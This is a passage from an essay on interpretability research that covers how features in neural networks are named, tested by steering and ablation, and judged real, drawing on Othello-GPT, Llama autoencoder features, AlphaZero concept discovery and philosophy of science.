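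The colours can be worked out from the activations, so the older description was not false, and Nanda and colleagues say their results do not contradict the earlier ones. But someone who used that description to predict the effect of a fixed edit would have been wrong on half of the turns.

The better name does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network increasingly computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board could be read, although one would expect it to work out the board first. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use shortcuts late in the game, when most of the few empty squares are legal moves. Steering still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network was still using the board. Nanda and colleagues found weaker support for a direction they named "flipped", for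 discs that the latest move had turned over. Subtracting it reduced the errors only from 1.69 to 0.49.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including versions of Llama and Mistral. They used an unsupervised method to recover the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and found that the models had learned similar board features. This is good evidence that networks trained on moves tend to learn the board. But reading the board accurately from a network does not by itself show which description of the squares the network uses.

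In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023), the philosopher Tim Räz explains why a first description of a component can be wrong. One method he discusses matches neurons to concepts from a fixed list. For example, it finds an "airplane" neuron in a network that had learned to recognise scenes such as hangars. The best match may be wrong if the right concept is not on the list, as "mine" was not among Li and colleagues' three labels. People who inspect the images themselves are not limited to a list, but the same part of an image can fit many descriptions. Räz suggests that where we see a plane, the network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

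### Coffee and coffins

The rules of Othello narrow down the likely names for features in a network that plays the game. The features of a language model could have a much wider range of names, and there are too many of them for people to name by hand. In 2024, the AI company Anthropic used sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Another was labeled "transit infrastructure". When researchers set this second feature to five times its maximum activation and asked for the best way to get to a nearby shop, the model suggested walking across a bridge instead of just walking.

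In a second study that year, Anthropic researchers were more cautious about labels. Steering a feature labelled "neutrality and impartiality" lowered the model's score on a test of social bias, as the name would suggest. But the researchers warned that people should treat automatic labels only as hypotheses, and noted that steering a feature whose label concerned discrimination might change discriminatory answers without predictably increasing or decreasing them.

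Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated this kind of work on Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. Another language model had written the labels, and some of them were good. For example, a layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and steering towards it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

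A feature in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responded to "coffee shop" but also to "coffin". Ronge and colleagues asked the model to complete a sentence about what five people lowered at a funeral. Normally the model wrote "coffin", but when they steered away from the feature it wrote "casket". The edit had suppressed the word but not its meaning, as one would expect if the feature represents the letters "coff".

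They found a similar problem with a feature labelled "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts", which also responded to words such as "morsel" and "morals". Steering towards it had these effects:

| Start of the text | Normal continuation | Steered continuation |
|---|---|---|
| "A country in North Africa is called" | Algeria | Morocco |
| "My day starts" | With a cup of coffee | In the morning, with a "morning routine" |

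If Ronge and colleagues had tried only the sentence about Africa, the edit would have seemed to confirm the label. The label fails on the second sentence, where a feature for Morocco and a feature for words containing *mor* should have different effects. But the evidence is limited because each result is a single continuation, and a text that starts "My day starts" might well mention the morning without any steering. To measure the effect, researchers would need to generate many continuations with and without the edit and count the words containing *mor*.

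Ronge and colleagues start from Freiesleben's definition, under which a network component represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and manipulating it changes the concept's role in the output. The "coff" feature would probably meet both conditions for coffee, since it responds to the word and suppressing it should make the word less likely. Researchers therefore also need to check that the component stays inactive when the concept is absent and that editing it doesn't affect other concepts.

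### Similar labels and fragile steering

A feature's label often gives little information about how it differs from similar features. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features in Llama whose labels mentioned coffee. Three were labelled "references to coffee", yet they responded to different words and had different effects when steered. For each of five coffee features in layer 18, the researchers listed ten words or phrases that should fit its label better than the other four labels. For example, they chose "barista" and "latte art" for a feature labelled as cafés and coffee culture, and "caffeine" and "beans" for the general coffee feature. If the labels were precise, each list should have activated its own feature most strongly. Only two of the five lists did, when one would be expected to by chance.

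This test made features that depend on context look weak, because it used lists of isolated words. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" stayed inactive on the word "coffee" alone, but responded after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison. Its label was also wrong, and something like "what somebody drinks" would have fitted better.

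Other labels were too narrow. One feature, labelled as references to climate change, was active on 96.67 per cent of all tokens. A label based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly may describe them correctly but give almost no information about what the feature does elsewhere.

The effect of steering also depended on its strength. When Ronge and colleagues asked the model for a favourite sport and steered weakly towards a tennis feature, its answer changed from baseball to soccer. It chose tennis only at twice the strength. Steering towards a feature labelled as the effects of coffee on health made the model choose coffee at a strength of 5 but hot tea at 6 and 8, by which point its grammar had begun to deteriorate. When they steered towards a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" and asked for an example of a bird, the model named the American robin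 at all three strengths they tried.

Some of these examples are stronger evidence against the labels than others. Weak steering can change randomly sampled text in ways unrelated to the feature, so the answer "soccer" is poor evidence against the label "tennis". The robin is harder to dismiss because it appeared at several steering strengths, although a feature can detect pigeons without controlling whether the model mentions them. Ronge and colleagues also chose examples to illustrate problems, so we can't use their results to estimate what share of labels is wrong. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model by current standards, and a larger dictionary might have separated "coffee" from "coffin".

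They conclude that AI safety research should worry less about what a feature represents and more about whether its effects on the output are predictable. They compare this with medicine, where regulators approve drugs on trial evidence without requiring a full account of how the drugs work. Test evidence alone may be enough for someone who will use an edit only in situations like those already tested. Predicting the effect in new situations requires some description of the component, so people need to know whether its name is right.

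### Can people predict the effect of a change?

A useful name should help people predict results they have not seen. In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this for an image-recognition network in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Researchers often explain a unit of such a network with a synthetic image that activates it as strongly as possible. Supporters of this method argued that these images isolate what causes the unit to respond, whereas natural photographs also contain things that merely accompany the cause.

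Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit, then two copies of a new photograph, each with a square patch covering a different area. They had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If the unit responded to dogs' eyes, for instance, they should have chosen the copy in which the eyes were visible. Fifty people recruited online took part in each version of the test, and two of the researchers took all the versions.

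| Images shown as an explanation | Online participants correct | Researchers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Natural photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. The explanations helped by only about 7 points, and the synthetic images were no better than ordinary photographs. People did fairly well without any explanation because they could use general knowledge about pictures. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden was right 63 per cent of the time. If the experiment had not also tested people without explanations, 67 per cent might have looked like good evidence that people understood the units.

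People who saw the same kind of explanation also often disagreed. Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was only 0.14 among participants who saw synthetic images and 0.33 among those who saw photographs. Some units were much easier than others, such as one that seemed to respond to a combination of yellow and black.

Zimmermann and colleagues changed the input and asked about a unit's activation. To test a name for a component that researchers can edit, the same design would need to ask about the network's output instead. Participants would read the name, then see two outputs for a new input and say which came from the edited network. A second group would do the task without the name, and a third with a rival name. If the first group does no better than the others, people have learned nothing useful from the name about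 the edit's effect.

### A procedure for testing a name

None of these studies runs every check, but together they suggest a procedure:

1. **Write down the name before testing it.** The description should state what activates the component, what does not, and what will happen when somebody increases or suppresses it. "Coffee" is too vague, because it does not settle whether espresso counts. "Any mention of coffee drinks, in any language, but not other words that contain the same letters" could turn out to be wrong.
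2. **Write down the rival names.** They should include simpler explanations, such as a particular word, a string of letters or a position in the sentence. They should also include a different way of dividing up the same facts, as "mine" and "theirs" did for black and white.
3. **Predict activations on new inputs.** These should include inputs that activate the component weakly or not at all, as well as the strongest examples. A random sample would immediately have exposed the climate feature that was active almost everywhere.
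4. **Predict the effects of new edits.** Researchers should choose contexts in which the rival names lead to different predictions, generate many outputs at several strengths, and include a run without any edit.
5. **Ask people to check samples.** They should judge the outputs without knowing which ones came from an edited network, and at least two people should judge each output so that the researchers can measure how often they agree.

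The result depends heavily on which inputs the researchers choose. Suppose they test the names "coffee" and "the letters *coff*" on 120 passages. The two names lead to the same prediction for 100 of these, and that prediction is right for 95. They lead to different predictions for the other 20, which include passages about coffins and espresso. Here "coffee" is right twice and "the letters *coff*" 18 times. Overall, "coffee" still scores 97 out of 120, or 81 per cent, and "the letters *coff*" scores 113, or 94 per cent. If the researchers had used only the 100 passages where the predictions agree, both names would have scored 95 per cent.

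Only the 20 passages on which the names disagree help us choose between them. If the names were equally good and each disagreement were a coin toss, "the letters *coff*" would win at least 18 of the 20 only about once in 5,000 attempts. The winning name may still be a poor one, so researchers should also report its score on a random sample to show how much of the component's ordinary behaviour it predicts.

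### Who decides what the variable is?

One objection to the whole procedure is that causal methods need well-defined variables but cannot supply them. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán has made this point about the claim that obesity shortens lives. The effect of a change in weight, like that of a change in total cholesterol, may depend on what causes the change, so the claim is unclear until someone specifies the intervention. On this view, "this attention head makes the model truthful" is not testable until someone decides what counts as truthful and what counts as a change in truthfulness alone.

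Researchers can set an activation to an exact number, but interpreting "this number rose by 2" as "the network became more truthful" depends on human judgement. Learning the components without labels still involves judgement, because researchers choose the data, the size of the dictionary and the requirement that few features be active at once.

Researchers who accept this argument can still make causal claims. They can define each concept in ordinary language, have a language model apply the definition to many texts, and ask people to audit a sample of its decisions. If they publish the definition and the audited samples, others can dispute a particular decision or propose a better definition. In 1991 the statistician David Freedman similarly argued for careful fieldwork over statistical sophistication. His example was John Snow, who went from house to house in the 1850s to find out which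 company supplied the water, and used what he found to show that cholera spread through water.

There is good reason to think names are not arbitrary, even though people choose them. People invented both "black" and "mine", but they did not decide how well a linear probe would read each of them, or what a fixed direction would do on White's turn. Once researchers have defined the variables, the network's behaviour can be evidence against them, as the coffin example was against "coffee".

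An experiment can only compare names that somebody has proposed. Li and colleagues' edits gave no sign that a better description existed, and nobody could have tested "mine" against "black" before someone thought of "mine". Even the best name proposed may be a poor one if the component responds to something people have no word for.

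## Handling components that no human word describes

A component can have a large effect on the output, outperform the alternatives and behave as a single unit, yet respond to something people have no word for. Researchers who find one can easily make either of two mistakes.

One way to handle a component that no human word describes is to discard it as noise. When a language model writes descriptions of features, a feature looks meaningless if its description predicts its activations badly, but the description may be wrong. Factor analysts run a similar risk, because interpretability is one of their usual criteria for keeping a factor.

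The other mistake is to give the component the nearest familiar name. In 2017, OpenAI reported that a single neuron tracked the sentiment of film reviews fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that what this neuron tracks probably differs systematically from human sentiment, and that the name encourages people to overlook the differences.

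Researchers can avoid both mistakes for a while, because they can run every test on an unnamed component except the one that checks its name. If editing the component has no more effect than editing a random direction, they have a good reason to discard it. If it passes, they still need a way to find out what it does.

### Looking for new ideas in a chess program

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games, and became far stronger than any person. Its neural network guides a search by suggesting moves and estimating who is winning. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that probes can read many human chess concepts from the network's activations. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, looked instead for ideas that human players lack. They published a revised version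 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

They represented each concept as a direction *v* in the activations of one layer. For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction along which the preferred line's activations extend at least as far at every step:

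v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻

Here z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ are the activations at step *t* of the preferred and rejected lines. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something. Among the directions that satisfied it, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to involve few neurons. (A direction of all zeros also satisfies the inequality, so the search has to exclude it somehow.)

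Comparing a preferred line with a rejected one at a single step leaves many candidate directions, because any direction passes if the preferred line's activations score higher along it. Suppose the activations are (3, 1, 2) on the preferred line and (1, 1, 4) on the rejected one. The direction (1, 0, 0) passes with scores of 3 and 1, and (0, 0, −1) passes with scores of −2 and −4. If the activations at the next step are (2, 0, 5) and (1, 2, 3), the first direction still passes, but the second fails with scores of −5 and −3. Schut and colleagues therefore compared each preferred line with several rejected lines that branched off at different points.

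To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, they used only positions where two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. They then filtered the directions twice:

1. **Can another network learn it?** They collected example positions for each direction and took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of them. They trained this student on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. For the concepts whose results they show, students improved much more than others that had studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the directions.
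2. **Is it new to human players?** They fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. At one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced activations that spanned 8,269 dimensions, against 7,857 for the human games. They kept a direction only if they could always rebuild it more accurately from the main dimensions of AlphaZero's games than from the same number for human games. This removed another 27.1 per cent.

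Of every 1,000 directions, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both. The second filter is a reasonable measure of novelty, but it detects only what is missing from the sampled human games, and players may know an idea they seldom use.

Neither filter shows that AlphaZero uses these directions to choose its moves. Schut and colleagues tested this only for familiar strategic themes, and found that steering along a theme's direction could help the network solve more puzzles on that theme.

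### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

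| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises about 5 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but a standard error calculated across these 13 concepts could not be much below 0.3. The evidence is therefore suggestive but weaker than they report, and they call the study a proof of concept.

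The grandmasters also had no control group. The student networks were compared with networks that studied random positions, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. The players may have learned only that the answer was likely to be a surprising move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that players of this standard always look for such moves. That may reduce the effect, but we can't tell by how much without a control group.

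In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop further forward, provoking a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's new position made a later queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn that sheltered its own king. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before studying the solutions and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues tentatively describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, but say it is unclear exactly what the examples have in common.

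Another grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about giving up a pawn to gain space. In a later puzzle on the same concept, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move because the opponent could try to keep the extra material. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. A wrong answer could therefore mean that a player understood the idea but did not trust it.

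### What teaching adds to editing

Unlike editing, teaching can show whether the examples a direction selects share something that another learner can detect and apply to new cases, without anyone having to put the shared idea into words.

But players could improve without acquiring the same concept. They might have learned a simpler rule, such as "improve a badly placed piece before attacking", that leads to the same move in many puzzles. Researchers could look for positions where the rule and AlphaZero's direction lead to different moves. They could also teach concept A to some players and concept B to others. If each group improved most on its own concept, a general taste for surprising moves could not explain the difference.

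Researchers could also test whether the players learned the same concept the network uses. They could ablate the direction and find positions where AlphaZero then chooses a different move. Players who had learned the concept should improve most on these positions. Even this result would show only that the players and the network agree on the positions tested.

### Coining a word

Researchers can score the moves in a chess puzzle, but most subjects have nothing similar to score. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose inventing new words for machine concepts, so that people can refer to them without assuming that they match human ones. A useful word would be general enough to apply often, but specific enough to be informative. They argue that long descriptions in existing words are not an adequate substitute. Without the word "house", people would communicate badly because they would have to describe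 a house every time they mentioned one, and they could not form words such as "houseboat".

That is a good argument for short names, but a name does not explain anything by itself. Psychologists coined such a name, *g*, and people still treated the factor as a thing. Hewitt and colleagues do not discuss this example.

Researchers can teach a language model a new word by adding it to the vocabulary and training only its embedding. One experiment used this method to try to capture the model's own standard of quality. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained the new word to favour the high-scoring answers over the low-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, Gemma gave those answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5, against 3.2 for "extremely not". The gap is modest, and the plain English word "good" might have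 produced much of it.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, ran fuller tests on a small Gemma model with seven concepts, including short answers, flattery and frequent use of the word "like". They measured how far each new word moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

share of gap closed = (score with word − usual score) / (score of examples − usual score)

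The average was 92 per cent. For single-sentence answers it was 98 per cent, which reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to about 2.

They also asked the model to describe each new word, then replaced the word in the prompt with its description. The descriptions closed 83 per cent of the gap on average. For frequent use of "like", the new word closed 103 per cent of the gap and its description only 32 per cent, so the description missed most of the word's effect.

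The model's synonyms were sometimes stranger. For an early version of the single-sentence word, it suggested "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median for another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 to 4. People would be unlikely to guess that "lack" meant "brief", so a description can reliably control a model without telling people what the model is responding to.

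In these tests, people chose the seven concepts in advance. Neither study applied the method to an unnamed component, but researchers could do so by training a word on texts that the model writes when they steer that component, then checking the model's descriptions in the same way.

### Stand-ins for concepts

An unnamed component may also not be a concept in the human sense. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reviews the evidence and concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and that single units often do not play the role of the concepts they supposedly represent. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) suggests that networks develop stand-ins, which play the same causal role as a concept in some set of tasks but fail to do so in at least one task outside that set. For example, the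 "coff" feature in Llama could stand in for coffee in some texts but fail in a text that mentions a coffin.

Boge's title alludes to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from the people around it. Machine-learning researchers use the name for networks that succeed by relying on cues that fail elsewhere. Boge is more concerned about networks that succeed because they have found a feature that generalises well but for which nobody has a concept. Predictions could then improve without people understanding any more than before.

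Researchers can change a task slightly to check whether a component is only a stand-in for a familiar concept, because they know what the concept would imply in the new task. When a component matches no familiar concept, they can still find out on which tasks it stops working. On Boge's account, a claim about such a component is incomplete unless it states the tasks for which it holds.

### Checking a direction against physics

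In a physical simulation, researchers can measure an edit's effects in units that do not depend on how anyone describes the component. Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, studied Walrus, a network trained on many simulations to predict how a physical system will change. They subtracted its average activations over smooth flows from its average activations over flows with vortices to get a vortex direction.

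Subtracting this direction removed vortices from a flow. That alone was weak evidence, because Walrus predicts the change from one moment to the next, so an edit that zeroed these changes would also have left the flow in its smooth starting state. But adding the direction to a smooth flow created vortices. The researchers found directions for diffusion and for the speed of the simulation in the same way.

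Fear and colleagues then tried the vortex direction on other systems. In a simulation of two gases, it produced more rotation, especially along shock fronts, where real vortices would be likely to form. In a chemical simulation with no fluid flow, it turned moving spots into spirals. "Vortex" is therefore a poor name for the direction, which they suggest may represent a more abstract idea of rotation or spiralling. Testing a random direction of the same size would show how readily spirals appear after any disturbance.

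The researchers judged the results from plots, and some did not fit the name "vortex". Subtracting the vortex direction should have flattened the pressure field but inverted it instead, although the inversion disappeared when they averaged the direction over all positions in the fluid. Strong steering also distorted the flow. The researchers did not determine whether the steered simulations are physically realistic.

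Measurements could show more than plots. For the diffusion direction, Fear and colleagues compared simulations with diffusion coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.000002. In a still fluid, the width of a blurred boundary grows with √(Dt), where *D* is the coefficient and *t* the time, so this fiftyfold difference should make the boundary about seven times as wide. If steering is equivalent to changing *D*, a single new value of *D* should explain the result at every moment, and an ordinary simulation with that value should match the steered one. They did not run this comparison.

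They also started from regimes that already had names. But the same measurements would work for a direction nobody could name. Researchers could record how it changes rotation, pressure and the width of boundaries, and check whether those changes keep the same proportions in other systems. They would still have to choose what to measure, so they could miss its effects on other quantities.

### Predicting without a name

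Researchers understand an unnamed component to the extent that they can predict what editing it will do. They could give it a neutral name such as K, record the effects of editing it on a range of inputs, and then write down predictions for new inputs. Suppose that a baseline of always predicting K's average effect has an error of 4 units, while predictions based on the nearest familiar word have an error of 3 and those based on the record have an error of 1. The record then removes 75 per cent of the baseline error (1 − 1/4), and the familiar word removes 25 per cent.

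Some of the new inputs should be of kinds that the record does not cover, such as the chemical simulation in the case of the vortex direction. If the predictions work only for inputs very similar to the recorded ones, the record is just a lookup table.

Predicting the effect of combined edits is a harder test. Suppose that steering K raises some output by 3 and steering another component, L, raises it by 2. Predicting a rise of 5 from steering both would be weak evidence of understanding, since effects add up in any nearly linear network. But if K and L both act through a unit that can add no more than 3, steering both will raise the output by only 3. Someone who predicted that would know something about how K works, even without a word for K.

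Such knowledge is limited by the edits that people have tried. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. You can't tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but you can with a magnet. Two accounts of K may likewise predict the same results for every edit tried so far but different results for an untried kind, so the record should state which kinds of edit and input it covers.

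## Deciding whether a component that passes is real

Even if a direction in activation space passes every check described so far, it may be only a convenient way of describing the network. Passing means that researchers can steer with it, that no alternative they tried works as well, and that they can predict its effects from its name. Philosophers of science have debated a similar question about electrons and other particles that nobody can see.

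### If you can spray them

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking described a search at Stanford University for particles with a fraction of the electron's charge. The experimenters had to adjust the charge on a tiny niobium ball. In Hilary Putnam's retelling in the London Review of Books, a friend told Hacking that they sprayed the ball with positrons to increase the charge and electrons to decrease it. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them, then they are real."

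Hacking thought that using electrons to investigate something else was a stronger reason to believe in them than using them to explain observations. In *Experimentation and scientific realism*, he calls such entities tools "not for thinking but for doing". Philosophers disagree about how his argument works. *What is Hacking's argument for entity realism?* (2016) sets out five readings, including one on which it is not an argument.

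A direction in activation space easily meets Hacking's criterion. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to Othello-GPT's activations to study how the network computes its moves, much as the Stanford team used electrons to look for other particles. But many other directions would meet it too, including most of the random ones that Danilov and colleagues tried at one layer.

Steering also differs from spraying because an electron gun emits particles that ordinary matter already contains, whereas steering writes a pattern into the network. Any list of numbers of the right length is a direction, so showing that a direction exists is trivial. It is much harder to show that the unedited network uses it. Steering alone cannot do that, so Hacking's criterion must be supplemented with ablation.

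### Spraying a hole

Gelfert argued in *Manipulative success and the unreal* (2003) that Hacking's criterion counts too many things as real, even in physics. One of his examples is the transistor, developed in 1947. It amplified a current only when the voltage ran the opposite way from what its inventors had planned, as if positive particles were entering the material instead of electrons.

Physicists call these carriers holes. A hole is a gap where an electron is missing, and it behaves like a bubble in a sea of electrons. Its positive charge comes from the atoms of the crystal, whose charge the missing electron no longer offsets. Holes are one kind of quasi-particle, a collective pattern that behaves like a particle. Another is the magnon. If the spins of *N* electrons in a magnet all point the same way, reversing one would reduce the total magnetisation by one unit. A magnon also reduces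 it by one unit, but all the electrons share the reduction, each tilting just enough to contribute 1/*N* of a unit.

Experimenters have used currents of quasi-particles to reverse the magnetisation of tiny magnets, so quasi-particles pass Hacking's test. Gelfert still calls them illusory, because physicists already know that a solid contains only atoms and electrons, and because no particular set of electrons makes up a given quasi-particle. The same electrons support many quasi-particles at once, so an experimenter cannot pick one out as a thing in its own right.

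Some physicists find this too strict. *Are quasi-particles real?* (2010), a post on a physics blog, agrees with Falkenberg that quasi-particles are as real as a share price. A share price depends on what many people do, but it still has effects, such as bankrupting an investor.

Like a magnon, a direction can be spread across many parts, each of which changes only slightly. If a direction of length 1 has 4,096 equal entries, each is 1/√4,096 = 1/64, so a push of 8 units changes each neuron by only 0.125. By Gelfert's first reason, the direction would be nothing more than a pattern in the neurons, but few researchers would claim it is more than that. The case for treating neurons as the basic parts is also weaker than the case for electrons, because later layers mostly use weighted sums of neurons.

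His second reason applies less to a single network, where a direction is a list of numbers that anyone can copy. It matters more when researchers speak of "the French feature" as if every dictionary contained it. Lin and Liu cite experiments in which Leask and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one, and some features broke down into combinations of others. A larger dictionary should find features that a smaller one misses, but the combinations make it harder to believe that there is one fixed list of features.

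Philosophers have since added to Hacking's criterion; *Making the unreal real* mentions observability, countability and persistence. Researchers can easily observe directions by reading the activations, but they can't count them until somebody decides which ones to include. A natural test of persistence would be to retrain the autoencoder and see whether the same direction returns.

### Something is there, but what is it?

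Manipulating something may give good evidence that it exists while revealing little about what it is. Baird (1988), in *Five Theses on Instrumental Realism*, imagines that IBM has secretly made diskettes that store information by radioactivity. Customers wrongly believe that the diskettes work magnetically, but they can save and retrieve their files, so they are right that something on the diskettes stores information.

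He also gives the example of James Watt, who in 1783 wrote down a recipe for making water by mixing one part "pure air" with two parts phlogiston and igniting them with a spark. Chemists later abandoned the theory of phlogiston, but the recipe works because Watt's phlogiston was hydrogen. Similarly, the edits that Li and colleagues made to Othello-GPT worked under the description "black or white", and Nanda and colleagues later found a better description.

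Baird applied the same distinction to computers. He wrote that people arguing about whether a program had real beliefs all agreed that something was happening on the chips, but disagreed about whether it resembled human thought. "Is this really the honesty feature?" is likewise mostly about resemblance, and a steering experiment can succeed whatever the answer is.

### Three views of what a feature is

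Some researchers treat features as the network's own units, which a good enough method would discover. If they are right, a component is real if it is one of these units, and a complete list of them would describe the whole network. Lewis Smith's *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) argues against the strong form of this view. Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but he doubts that they represent everything that way, or that every direction has a single meaning that people can understand.

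One of his examples is a network that represents coloured shapes, with three possible colours and three possible shapes. It needs only six features, but an autoencoder with room for more could learn nine, one for each combination. With ten colours and ten shapes, the numbers would be 20 and 100. A longer list of features can therefore be a worse description, and in the extreme a dictionary could hold one entry for every example.

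A direction may also have a role that makes no sense in isolation, like a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. Other knowledge may not correspond to any direction. AlphaZero prefers one move to another partly because its search finds better outcomes after it, and the reasons for that preference may not exist as a separate item anywhere in the system. So a network may act as if it had a goal even if a thorough search finds no component for that goal. Smith's criticism applies less strongly to a claim about a particular direction, and he says that his arguments do not invalidate existing interpretability results.

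Another view starts from the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, hold that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a faithful simplification of the network's causes and effects. Write *L* for the network, *H* for the algorithm, *i* for an edit to the network and ω(i) for the matching edit to the algorithm. A map τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The requirement is

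τ(L after edit i) = H after edit ω(i)

Editing the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the edit and running the algorithm.

In one task, a network sees two pairs of objects and must output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. Given two circles followed by a star and a moon, the correct output is "no", because only one pair matches. A natural algorithm decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two decisions. If researchers change the first decision to "different", the algorithm outputs "yes", and a network that implements it must do the same after the corresponding edit. Geiger and colleagues could not find these decisions in groups of neurons in a trained network, but they did find them after rotating the activations.

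On this view, a component represents something if it carries information about it, the network uses that information, and the component can be wrong. Suppose a network treats one pair of different faces as the same. An algorithm that included this mistake as a special rule would match the network perfectly and leave no error to explain. To say that the network misrepresented the faces, researchers must prefer a simpler algorithm without that rule, even though it fits slightly less well.

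Geiger and colleagues accept the proof that, with an unrestricted map, almost any network implements any algorithm that solves its task. They conclude that implementation alone explains little, and that a good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. For example, if a child who can do the task with shapes and faces really compares the two pairs, the child should also be able to do it with arrows. If the child fails, the supposed "same" representation covers only a limited range of objects. Because such predictions can turn out wrong, they are more useful for testing a component than asking whether it belongs on a complete list. But the right restriction on the map may vary between kinds of networks or tasks.

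On the third view, researchers ask only whether a component is useful for a stated purpose, not whether it is real. Joshi and colleagues describe a shift in 2025 towards this "pragmatic interpretability", which Neel Nanda and others advocated. Researchers choose a measurable task that should bring them closer to their real goal, then judge methods by how well they do on it. For example, a company that wants politer replies to customers could measure the politeness of replies to a set of complaints and adopt a steering direction if it works better than the alternatives, whether or not the model has a politeness variable.

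Relying on a test is sensible when the test resembles the intended use. Joshi and colleagues object that success on the test supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which the component would pass the test but fail at the real goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that failed when the data changed, and model edits that stopped working when somebody rephrased the question. A pragmatist can respond by choosing more varied tests, but this means checking which explanations survive, so the two approaches may converge in practice.

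### What kind of claim does the evidence support?

The three views disagree about what "real" means, but someone who holds any of them needs to know what an experiment measured. Joshi and colleagues use a ladder of three kinds of question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. For a direction *v* that supposedly represents politeness, the questions would be:

- **Association.** Do the activations extend further along *v* when the model writes politely?
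- **Intervention.** Does adding *v* make replies politer on average?
- **Counterfactual.** The model has just written a rude reply. Would this reply have been polite if the activation along *v* had been higher and other relevant conditions had stayed the same?

Evidence for one kind of claim does not by itself support a claim higher up the ladder. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable. That seems too pessimistic for edits that researchers can run, because they can rerun the same prompt with the edit in place. Deciding what to hold fixed in the rerun is harder. In the earlier example of a head whose loss other components partly repair, ablation lowers the logit difference by 0.9 if those components can react and by 3 if researchers prevent them, and both numbers are correct because they measure different effects.

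In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They classified the claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which some writers use loosely, so the result is better evidence of how easily readers could be misled than of how many findings are wrong.

They recommend stating three things:

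1. **The quantity estimated**, such as the average change in a politeness rating when researchers add *v* at a given strength.
2. **The edits allowed**, including the layer, the range of strengths and the inputs.
3. **The equivalence class left over**, meaning the explanations that would have produced the same results.

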